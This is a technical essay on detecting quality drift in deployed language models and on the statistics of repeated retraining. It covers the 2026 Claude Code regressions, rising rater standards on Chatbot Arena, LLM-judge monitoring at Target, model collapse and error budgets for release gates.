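On 4 March, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

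On 26 March, Anthropic released an update that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use did not catch the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

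On 16 April, Anthropic added a prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The drop in code quality after the last change was especially easy to blame on new weights, because the change arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. The drop also appeared in Opus 4.6, which had been in use since February. Testing Opus 4.6 with and without the instruction showed that the prompt alone could cause the drop.

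The 2025 faults affected models that customers reached directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API), but the 2026 changes did not. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) adds that the weights did not change. A test that sent prompts straight to the API would therefore have found nothing wrong in 2026. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to release changes gradually if they might reduce intelligence.

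A product can switch models without showing it in the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts, and Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. A monitor that ignored those entries would count Opus 4.8's mistakes against Fable 5, so Fable 5 would seem to get worse if the screening became stricter.

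### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Users can also become harder to satisfy. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

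The study covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were supposedly frozen. Each was either a dated version that its developer had promised not to change, such as gpt-4-0314, or an open model with published weights. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared later votes on each pair of models with earlier votes on the same pair:

$$\text{BothBad}=\alpha_{\text{pair}}+\beta\cdot\text{months}+\text{error}$$

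$\alpha_{\text{pair}}$ accounts for each pair's usual rejection rate, so $\beta$ measures how the votes on an unchanged pair moved over time. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, against an overall average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

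The choice between the two answers was much steadier. In 2024, when 92% of the votes took place, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A simple model explains how both results can be true. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the qualities of the two answers as the voter sees them, and $r$ is the lowest quality the voter will accept, the vote is "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_A,q_B)<r$$

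Suppose two answers have qualities of 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 votes for the first answer. If the threshold rises to 7, the same voter rejects both, though the first answer is still better. Rising standards therefore affect star ratings and thumbs-up buttons more than the side-by-side choices that Meta collects from annotators.

A change in who votes does not explain the whole rise. Among voters active for at least a month, the same person's rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. The study identifies people by network address, so one "person" may be several people. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote.

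Harder prompts could also have caused the trend, but the voting log contains no prompt text. It does record the language and several ratings of difficulty. Adjusting for these and for the form of the conversation reduced the trend only slightly, to 1.57 points. For easy, single-turn prompts in English, the trend was 1.30 points.

### Were the models really frozen?

A fixed model version can still run with a new system prompt, a different length limit or a faulty server. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore checked whether the length of each model's answers stayed the same. A model passed if its answer length trended by less than 0.5% a month, or by less than 1% a month if the trend was not statistically significant. Only 8 of the 40 models passed.

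This is a strict test, and some models failed because their estimates were noisy. But 24 of the 40 had trends about twice their standard error or larger, and chance alone would produce about two such trends. Answers from Llama-3-70B grew by 5.9% a month, while those from Claude 3 Opus shrank by 3.2%.

People may have asked for different things over time, which would change the length of answers without any change to the models. The check adjusts only for the opposing model, prompt length and whether the prompt was in English. Still, a general shift in prompts doesn't easily explain why two models moved in opposite directions over roughly the same months. Changes in how the models were served probably account for some of these trends.

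The main estimate therefore can't be treated as a measure of changing standards alone, because most of the models may not have given the same answers throughout. The study best addresses this problem with a separate estimate for pairs in which both models had stable lengths. Rejections in those pairs still rose by 1.16 points a month, with a standard error of 0.16. That is about a third less than in the main estimate, and it is based on only 42,103 votes, or 3% of the sample.

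The length-stable pairs were better models, with an average rejection rate of 11.9%. Relative to that average, their monthly rise was 9.7%, almost the same as the 10.0% for the full sample, so their smaller absolute rise doesn't mean that serving changes caused the missing third. However, stable length doesn't prove stable quality, because a fault that replaced a few correct tokens with wrong ones could leave the length unchanged.

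The similarity between models is stronger evidence. Of 18 frozen models with many votes, 17 showed a significant rise in rejections. For each model, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the month-by-month rise from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that rise from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Separate faults at many companies would be unlikely to produce such similar timing. A change on Arena itself could, but rejections also rose between changes to its voting page.

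So standards on Arena very probably rose, but the size of the rise is less certain than the small standard error suggests. We can't tell from the votes whether people demanded more or noticed more flaws. Arena's visitors enjoy comparing models, so their standards may have risen faster than those of customers asking about a refund.

At the lower estimate of 1.16 points a month, rejections would rise by nearly 6 points in five months without any change in the model. At 1.71 points a month, they would rise by almost 9. A concurrent control, such as Keeta's GPT-5.4, should remove most of this rise.

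### A test that contained only prime numbers

A poorly chosen test can make a change in style look like a collapse in ability. In an early and widely reported case, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had updated these models, so the question was whether the updates had made them worse.

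One task was to say whether a number was prime. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But every number in the test was prime, so a model that couldn't tell primes from composites would have scored 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime".

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had found a change in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability. They expected behaviour to vary much more than capability, because further training can bring out or suppress an ability without removing it. *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* reports that they also tested the models on numbers that were not prime, and that the models did far better.

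Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added as many composite numbers to the test as it had primes. On this balanced version, GPT-4 scored 84% in March and 51% in June. The June score is about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time, so performance on this prompt did deteriorate. The revised test doesn't show whether a different prompt would have restored it, but the change was a regression for anyone whose product was built around the old prompt.

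The study's coding test had a similar weakness. It counted an answer as a failure if the full text would not run as a program, and the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. The marks are easy to remove, but the test failed the code even if it would run without them.

### When the judge's prompt changes

Many developers now use a language model as the judge, which makes the monitoring system sensitive to prompts and formats too. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at the American retailer Target. Every four hours, OpenAI's model o3 scores a sample of product recommendations from 1 to 10, and scores of 3 or below trigger an alert. The system found real defects, including one that recommended an adult horror novel alongside a children's board book.

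To test the judge, two reviewers labelled 498 recommendations as acceptable or poor, and a third settled their disagreements. The main measure of accuracy is AUC, the probability that the judge gives a poor recommendation a lower score than an acceptable one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{poor}}<s_{\text{good}})+\tfrac12P(s_{\text{poor}}=s_{\text{good}})$$

Target then changed the judge's response format and scoring instructions but kept the descriptions of what made a good recommendation. The table shows the AUC of three judges on the labelled recommendations Target used to compare methods. A perfect judge gets an AUC of 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

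| Judge | Original prompt | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.871 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5 | 0.836 | 0.528 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.856 | 0.668 |

The fall of 0.04 for o3 is within the uncertainty of the separate estimates, whose 95% intervals overlap. Nesen and colleagues don't report a paired comparison. GPT-5 was clearly damaged, since its performance fell to little better than guessing.

Target kept the new prompt for o3 because it produced fewer unreadable responses and fewer alerts for staff to check. The share of recommendations that triggered an alert fell from 24.1% to 20.3%. On a chart, this drop would look like an improvement in the recommendations, but they had not changed. For substitute products, the judge flagged 63% of the poor recommendations with the old prompt and only 32% with the new one.

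The model behind the judge could also change without notice, so Target added two checks on the monitor's history. The first compares each run with the previous seven days and warns if the average score falls by 1.5 points, the alert share rises by 15 percentage points, or the average score rises by a suspicious 2 points. The second compares the last seven days with the last 30 and warns if the average score is 1 point lower or the alert share is 10 percentage points higher.

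These thresholds are too wide for some of the changes that matter. Target's new prompt lowered the alert share by about 4 points, but the checks on that share flag only large rises. A slow decline can also go undetected because these baselines move with it. If the score falls steadily, the seven-day average lags by 3.5 days and the 30-day average by 15, so the gap between them equals 11.5 days of decline. The score would have to fall by about 2.6 points a month to trigger a warning, so it could fall steadily from 7 to 3 over two months without triggering one.

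Target also can't tell from a warning whether the judge or the recommendations changed, the same ambiguity TikTok faced after upgrading its relevance model. Nesen and colleagues therefore intend the checks to complement regular rescoring of a fixed calibration set.

### Stored prompts, stored answers and human labels

A developer who suspects a serving fault can replay stored prompts on stored weights. If an old version now answers differently than it did last month, retraining cannot be the reason. The replay has to go through the live servers and the current product software, since a clean test machine might avoid the fault. The replay would also have needed a session with a pause of more than an hour to catch the bug that erased Claude's reasoning.

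Because replies vary by chance, the replay needs many repetitions. Suppose the correct next token after a stored prompt has a probability of 97%. In 1,000 replays, the model should sample another token about 30 times. If a fault drops the correct token once in every 50 attempts, the count rises to about 49, which is 3.6 standard errors higher. Repeating a few prompts with well-known answers can therefore reveal a fault whose effect would be diluted in a broad benchmark.

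Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, recommends testing for this kind of drift even when a provider promises a fixed version. The method comes from audits of which brands language models recommend, and Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on it, but the statistical tests are standard. One is the population stability index, which compares the shares of each outcome in two periods:

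$$\sum_i(q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

This equals the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions. For the online shop's two sets of outcomes, it is 0.085.

The developer can measure how much raters' standards have risen by mixing stored answers with new ones and asking today's raters to judge them without knowing which are which. Suppose raters rejected 17% of the stored answers in March, and in August they reject 24% of the same answers and 26% of the new ones. Stricter standards then account for 7 points of the 9-point rise in rejections, and the other 2 may come from worse answers or harder prompts. Running the old model on the new prompts would separate those two causes.

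Chen, Zheng and Zhu consider stored pairs of prompts and answers a stricter reference than frozen models, which are still given new prompts. They also advise publishing the unadjusted rating beside the adjusted one, because an unchanged product does serve people less well if they now need more from an assistant.

Because the judge can change, the developer needs a reference set with human labels. Before a planned change to the judge's model, prompt or response format, the developer can also score this set with both the old and new setups. Small sets give only rough estimates. With Target's 421 recommendations, the margin of error on o3's AUC was about 0.04, as large as the change in question, and halving it would take roughly four times as many labels. The labels aren't fully reliable either, since Target's two reviewers agreed on only 85% of the recommendations before the third reviewer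 stepped in.

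## What theory and simulation say about repeated retraining

The public records of scheduled retraining are short. TikTok's covers 20 weekly candidates and Taobao's covers ten daily updates. Neither company reran the process from the same starting point to see how much of the outcome was due to chance. Mathematical models can run for thousands of cycles from any starting point, but they leave out most of what happens in a real product.

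### When retraining stops changing the model

A deployed model affects the data that its successor learns from. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, therefore charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. They ask under what conditions a developer who keeps retraining on such data will reach a *fixed point*, a model that retraining leaves unchanged.

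Suppose the online shop trains a small model to predict what share of customers will return an item by post, and its assistant mentions postal returns more often when the prediction is high. If the model predicts a share of $\theta$, the actual share is $0.3+0.5\,\theta$. A prediction of 0.90 leads to an actual share of 0.75, so the next model predicts 0.75. The one after that predicts 0.675, and the predictions keep falling towards 0.60. A prediction of 0.60 is correct, so retraining doesn't change it. If the first model predicts 0.10, the predictions rise towards 0.60.

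In general, the retraining rule is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights of version $t$, $\mathcal D(\theta_t)$ is the distribution of data that appears while that version is in service, $z$ is one record from it, and $\ell$ is the loss. Each version minimizes the average loss on the data that its predecessor brought about. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the versions converge to a single fixed point if

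$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

- $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to the model. When the weights move by a distance of 1, the data distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the weights change. A large $\gamma$ means that one set of weights is clearly the best for any given data.
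- $\beta$ is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change when the data or the weights change.

In the shop's example with a squared-error loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$, which holds because $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also reports that each cycle multiplies the remaining distance to the fixed point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that factor is 0.5, less than 0.1% of the initial distance remains after ten cycles, but if it is 0.9, up to about 12% can remain after twenty.

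Retraining may never settle if the data respond abruptly to the model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that such jumps are common, for example when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. They prove that a random mixture of models can still be stable, however the data respond. But the number of deployments their method needs grows with the number of weights, so TikTok's 7-billion-parameter rewriter would need billions. The method also requires a convex loss, which large neural networks don't have.

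A fixed point can also be a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example that satisfies Perdomo and colleagues' condition, so retraining converges, but the final model has the highest possible loss on the data its deployment produces. At a fixed point, every candidate would score the same as the deployed model, so a release gate that compares only those two would show no change whether retraining had reached the best model or the worst.

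### When the model strongly influences its data

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the model's influence is too strong for that condition. Suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. The average watching time is then

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid X]=a\,f^*(X)+b\,h(X)$$

where $X$ is the video, $Y$ is the watching time, and $h$ is the deployed model's prediction. The *stable signal* $f^*$ is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the two influences. If training also penalizes large predictions with strength $\delta$, each new model $f_{t+1}$ is

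$$f_{t+1}=\frac{a\,f^*+b\,f_t}{1+\delta}$$

With $a=1$, $b=3$ and no penalty, any distance from the fixed point triples every cycle. With a penalty of $\delta=6$, the distance shrinks to three-sevenths of its previous value each cycle. For two videos with stable signals of 10 and 5 minutes, the predictions then settle at 2.5 and 1.25 minutes. These are too low, but they rank the videos correctly, which is enough for a platform that only has to order its videos.

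Hardt concludes that if a click depends 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality, retraining will still eventually settle on quality. This can be slow, since with those numbers 12% of the original distortion remains after 20 cycles. The ranking can also be wrong if the model influences some items more than others. With $a=1$ and no penalty, the prediction for a 10-minute video that the model doesn't influence stays at 10, while the prediction for an 8-minute video with $b=0.5$ ends up at 16.

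A stable signal can also be undesirable. TikTok's relevance model gave extra keywords a higher score no matter which rewriter added them, so that bias was a stable signal too. Hardt's result is a reason to expect retraining to find whatever the feedback consistently rewards, including what the designers rewarded by mistake.

Hardt also applies the idea to language models that train on a mixture of real text and the previous model's output. If a share $\lambda$ of the training data comes from the previous model, each cycle multiplies the difference from the real distribution by $\lambda$. With 10% real text, 12% of the initial difference remains after 20 cycles. The difference still approaches zero if the share of real text shrinks over time, as long as the sum of the shares over all cycles is infinite.

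Keeping all the old data makes the correction much slower, because generated text from early versions stays in the pool. If the pool starts as large as one cycle's additions and 10% of each addition is real, about 77% of the initial difference remains after 20 cycles. These results are purely mathematical. They assume unlimited data and that generated text enters the pool unselected, whereas most products described here train on outputs that scored well.

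### Training on selected outputs

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add selection. In each cycle, the model produces $K$ outputs and a person picks one. The chance of picking an output is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward plus a random term for personal taste. The next version trains on a mixture of the selected outputs and a fixed set of *reference data*, which could be real data or samples from the original model:

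$$P_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,S_t+\alpha\,R$$

Here $P_{t+1}$ is the next version's output distribution, $S_t$ is the distribution of outputs people selected from version $t$, $R$ is the distribution of the reference data, and $\alpha$ is the share of reference data in the mixture.

Suppose the shop's assistant has two phrasings, A and B, each with a share of 50%, and A's reward is 0.1 higher. A customer who sees one of each picks A 52.5% of the time. With $K=2$ and no reference data, A's share rises to 51.2% after one week, 73% after 20 weeks and 99% after 100. If 10% of the training data always comes from the original even split, A's share settles at 61%. The reference data therefore limit the harm if the higher reward was a mistake, but they also prevent most of the improvement if A really is better.

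Zhao, Fu and Pham prove that without reference data the model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs among those the original model could produce. The end point is therefore very sensitive to errors in the measured reward. The model ends up producing only A if A's measured reward is 0.01 too high, and only B if it is 0.01 too low. The total variation distance between those two outcomes is 1, the maximum. But an advantage of 0.01 would take A from 50% to only 52.5% in 20 weeks, so a developer would be unlikely to notice this instability in a record as short as TikTok's.

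With reference data, they prove convergence to a single distribution from any starting point if

$$\alpha>\frac{K-1}{K}$$

The condition therefore requires more than 50% reference data for a choice between two outputs, and about 97% for a choice among 30, the number of rewrites TikTok generates for each search. Few developers would use that much. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, since the two phrasings settle with only 10%. It is not known whether the loop always converges below the threshold. In the idealized case of unlimited $K$, any positive share of reference data is enough if the original model is the reference and gives the best outputs some probability, under a few technical conditions.

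Above the threshold, small reward errors have limited effects. If every output's reward is wrong by at most $\eta$, the total variation distance between the models trained with and without the error never exceeds

$$\frac{\eta\,\rho}{4(1-\rho)},\qquad \rho=K(1-\alpha)$$

For $K=2$ and errors of up to 0.1, the limit is 0.1 with 60% reference data and about 0.006 with 90%. For errors of up to 1 and 60% reference data, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. The result therefore offers little protection against a reward that is badly wrong about one kind of output.

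The proofs assume unlimited data, training that reproduces the mixture exactly, and rewards and reference data that never change. For finite $K$, they also assume that personal tastes vary equally for every output. That would be false if, for example, customers disagree more about jokes than about plain answers.

### What happened to model collapse

Early studies, in 2023 and 2024, described *model collapse*. When each version trained only on its predecessor's output, rare outputs disappeared first, and the model drifted towards what it already produced most often. These findings led to fears that generative models would ruin the training data for later models.

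The severe results came from discarding the real data. Gilestro (2026) notes in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that the first collapse study itself found only minor degradation when 10% of the original data stayed in the mixture. Later work found that models also avoided collapse if developers added generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. In one of Gilestro's own experiments, a small image generator trained on handwritten digits went from thirty distinct kinds of image to one within fifteen generations without real data, but kept all thirty when about 10% of the data was real.

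Selection makes the problem harder because it favours some outputs in every cycle. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes mixing in real data as only a partial remedy in that case. For example, in the 61% result above, the reference data stop phrasing A from taking over but don't restore the original even split.

### How neutral drift arises

Even without selection or a biased reward, a model's habits can change over time. Suppose A and B earn the same reward. Each starts at 50%, and each week the shop samples 100 outputs from the current model and trains the next one to match how often A and B appear in that sample.

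Let $X_t$ be A's share in week $t$. The next week's share equals $X_t$ on average, but random sampling gives it a variance of $X_t(1-X_t)/100$. In the first week the variance is 0.0025, which is a standard deviation of 0.05. If the sample contains 55 As, the next model produces A 55% of the time, and the share has no tendency to return to 50%.

The deviations therefore accumulate. Averaging over the possible samples gives

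$$\mathbb E\big[X_{t+1}(1-X_{t+1})\big]=0.99\;\mathbb E\big[X_t(1-X_t)\big]$$

This quantity starts at 0.25 and shrinks by 1% a week. Since the average of $X_t$ stays at 0.5, the variance is the part of 0.25 that has been lost:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_t)=0.25\,\big(1-0.99^{\,t}\big)$$

After 20 weeks the variance is 0.0455, so the standard deviation is about 0.21. If many shops started with the same model, about a third would have a share of A below 29% or above 71% by then, although the average reward would be the same in all of them. If the process continues, one phrasing replaces the other after about 139 weeks on average.

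Now suppose that each of the 100 training examples has a 10% chance of coming from the original even split. The variance $V_t$ then follows

$$V_{t+1}=0.81\,V_t+\frac{0.25-0.81\,V_t}{100}$$

The first term is smaller than $V_t$ because the reference data reduce last week's deviation by a tenth. The second term is the new sampling noise. The two balance when the variance reaches 0.0126, a standard deviation of about 0.11.

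| Weeks | Standard deviation without reference data | Standard deviation with 10% reference data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 52 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

The reference data make little difference in the first few weeks, when most of the variation comes from recent samples. Their main effect is to stop the variation from growing.

Biologists call this process genetic drift, in which a gene variant can spread through a small population without being useful. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares the loss of variety in self-trained language models to genetic drift. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats retraining as a random walk in which larger samples make the steps smaller.

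With 10,000 outputs a week instead of 100, the standard deviation after 20 weeks would be only 0.02, so a product with millions of logged requests should drift very little in its common habits. But the drift in a particular habit depends on how many examples bear on it, and there may be few for an unusual kind of request. The calculation shows that chance alone can produce changes like those behind TikTok's three apparently neutral rejections, but it can't be used to predict their size.

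### How much reference data is enough?

Gilestro derives a general formula for how much variety survives. If each cycle adds $m$ real examples to a much larger number of generated ones, the share of the original variety that remains in the long run is approximately

$$\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

Variety here means the probability that two random outputs differ. One real example per cycle preserves two-thirds of this variety, and ten preserve 95%, regardless of the number of generated examples. In the shop's case, ten real examples would eventually limit the standard deviation to about 0.11, whether the total was 100 examples or 1,000.

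This is good news for common outputs but not for rare ones. If an output makes up one in 10,000 real examples, each cycle needs about 10,000 real examples to include it once on average, and some cycles will still miss it by chance. The topic of the examples also matters. In one simulation with ten topics, using all the real data on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading the same amount over all ten preserved 7%. A shop worried about its Spanish replies would therefore do better to add real Spanish conversations than more conversations in general.

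Real networks don't copy frequencies exactly. In Gilestro's experiments, networks that generated sequences spread some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts. The image generator favoured its most common outputs and lost variety faster.

### A neutral case in reinforcement learning

The toy model copies samples, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts probabilities according to rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse reinforcement learning with an imperfect checker, such as a set of programming tests that passes some wrong programs and fails some correct ones. They summarize the checker's quality as

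$$J=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{correct})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})$$

If the tests accept 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.6. With $p$ as the probability of a wrong answer, $\eta$ as the learning rate (not the reward error above) and $\sigma(p)$ as the standard deviation of the rewards, training changes $p$ at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

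When $J$ is positive, wrong answers become rarer and eventually disappear, and a noisy checker only slows this down. When $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. When $J$ is zero, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so training doesn't change the share of wrong answers on average. The share still varies by chance because the answers are sampled, and Rad and colleagues also compare this variation to genetic drift. Its typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers sampled per prompt.

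Drift at $J=0$ can be harmful when answers with the same reward differ in quality. If the shop's reward is the same for "30 days to return" and "14 days to return", the share of correct answers can drift just as the shares of the two phrasings did.

Changes between equally rewarded answers aren't always neutral, however. When $J$ is positive, the equations predict that the correct answer that was most common at the start will displace the others. If two correct answers have shares of 55% and 45%, the first answer's lead grows because the model samples it more often and so strengthens it more. Training can therefore enlarge a small lead that one phrasing gained by chance. The effect fades as wrong answers disappear, since the checker then has less to distinguish. It vanishes in a version of the equations that penalizes each step's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the current model, where equally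 rewarded answers keep their relative shares.

Rad and colleagues tested the role of $J$ by training the open model Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. This result supports the predicted boundary at $J = 0$ within a single training run, but the experiment didn't measure how far a neutral habit drifts over months of releases.

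### Shared parameters

In the toy model, the choice between two phrasings is independent of everything else, but a real network produces every reply with the same weights, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, measured how similar the network's internal features are for different texts, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B.

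Tomihari shows that when features are this similar, one part of the update barely depends on context. If a reply containing a certain word earns a positive reward, this part raises that word more than any other, even after unrelated prompts. The rewarded words come from the model's own samples, so the update tends to strengthen what the model already prefers. This could explain why reinforcement learning often reduces the variety of a model's output.

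A chance change in one kind of reply could therefore spread to many others, much as mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The drift would then be larger than the toy model predicts from the total number of samples, because deviations on different prompts would no longer be independent and so would not cancel out.

### Changing users

Zhao, Fu and Pham also assume that people's preferences stay fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences move towards whatever the generative model has been producing. Without reference data, any output with a large enough initial advantage can take over, because the model produces more of it and people come to like it more. They prove that adding enough reference data makes every starting point lead to the same result.

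In a test with an image generator and simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats took over. With 90% reference data, all ten kinds of image stayed close to equal shares in both cases.

The users' preferences moved only 1% of the remaining distance each round, so most of this takeover probably came from repeated selection rather than changing tastes. With the experiment's settings, the proof would require fewer than one example in ten billion to be generated, whereas the stable runs used 10% generated examples.

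Wei and colleagues also looked for a cheaper mixture that would keep four of the ten kinds of image above 8% each. An equal mixture of all ten kinds failed when it made up 50% of the training data and succeeded at 80%. A mixture designed around the four kinds succeeded at 33% and cost about two-thirds as much as the successful equal mixture. Each result comes from a single run, but the results agree with Gilestro's finding that real data protect mainly the subjects they cover.

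### Human repair

None of these loops includes a release gate, a rollback or an engineer who notices strange behavior. In Zhao, Fu and Pham's version, each newly trained model replaces the previous one, however bad it is.

Adding a gate to the toy model reduces the drift only slightly. Suppose the shop rejects any candidate whose share of phrasing A differs from the deployed model's by more than 10 percentage points. It would reject about one candidate in thirty, and the standard deviation after 20 weeks would fall only from 0.21 to about 0.19. As with the length of TikTok's rewrites, a limit on the total change would work better. Keeping the share within 10 points of the original 50% would stop the drift, but the shop would reject many more candidates once the share was near the limit.

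People also change the reward, as TikTok did when it added a length penalty. This moves the fixed point that retraining was approaching. Hardt analyzes feedback that changes over time and finds that the effect of the starting model still fades if the model's influence is weak enough or the penalty strong enough. But the versions may no longer converge to a single model. In a product like Taobao's, which updates its reward every day, the model could keep moving toward new fixed points for as long as the product runs.

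## Deciding whether to release each of many updates

TikTok used its gate to make 20 release decisions in five months. Each could have been a *false release*, which lets through a candidate no better than the deployed model, or a *false hold*, which stops a sound one. A rule that looks strict for a single decision can still produce many errors of both kinds over a year.

### How errors add up

Suppose a gate tests each candidate for improvement at the usual 5% level, so a candidate exactly as good as the deployed model passes by luck one time in twenty. If 20 such candidates arrive in a row, the chance that at least one passes is

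$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

Wen and colleagues' release rule at TikTok requires all three reward metrics to rise but accepts a rise of any size, so it leaves no margin for chance. If those metrics vary independently, a candidate only as good as the current model passes this part of the rule one time in eight, and at least one of 20 such candidates would pass 93% of the time. Releasing an equally good model does little harm, but slightly worse candidates pass almost as often, and their losses can accumulate.

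Alarms cause the opposite error, which is holding back sound candidates. If a gate has four independent stability alarms and each goes off for 1% of sound candidates, it holds 3.9% of them (1 − 0.99⁴), or about two a year with weekly retraining. At 5% per alarm, it holds 18.5%, or almost ten a year. TikTok had three stability holds in 20 weeks. Four such alarms, each with a 4% false-alarm rate, would produce that many on average even if every candidate were sound. Alarms that tend to go off together, as those for length and cut-offs probably do, cause fewer needless holds.

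### An error budget

A developer can limit the total risk by setting a maximum chance of making any false release in the series, such as 5%, and dividing it among the decisions. This works because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors are not independent.

An even split over 20 decisions allows 0.25% for each, but then nothing is left for the 21st. For a series with no planned end, the shares have to shrink fast enough that their sum stays within the budget. One common schedule gives update number $r$ the share

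$$\delta_r=\frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{0.05}{r^2}$$

These shares add up to exactly 5%, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The last column of the table shows how much test data the schedule requires, relative to an ordinary 5% test, to detect the same true gain 80% of the time.

| Update | Allowed chance of a false release | Lead needed (standard errors) | Test data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.9 | 1.2 times |
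| 2 | 0.76% | 2.4 | 1.7 times |
| 5 | 0.12% | 3.0 | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 0.030% | 3.4 | 3.0 times |
| 20 | 0.0076% | 3.8 | 3.5 times |
| 52 | 0.0011% | 4.2 | 4.2 times |

The data requirement grows slowly even though the allowed error falls very quickly. Held candidates also count towards $r$, because every test adds another chance of error.

In simulations of medical software, Feng and colleagues found that release policies with guaranteed error rates limited gradual decline without blocking many useful updates. However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees require the data to come from the same distribution throughout. Search logs change from week to week, so even a sound test shows only that a candidate was better on the searches tested.

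### A guarantee for the agent's whole working life

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, apply an error budget to AI agents that analyse data and make yes-or-no decisions. One agent decides whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Another decides whether a test drug delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference drug. They aim to keep the risk of a wrong "yes", such as launching a feature that does nothing, to at most 5% for each decision, however often someone changes the agent.

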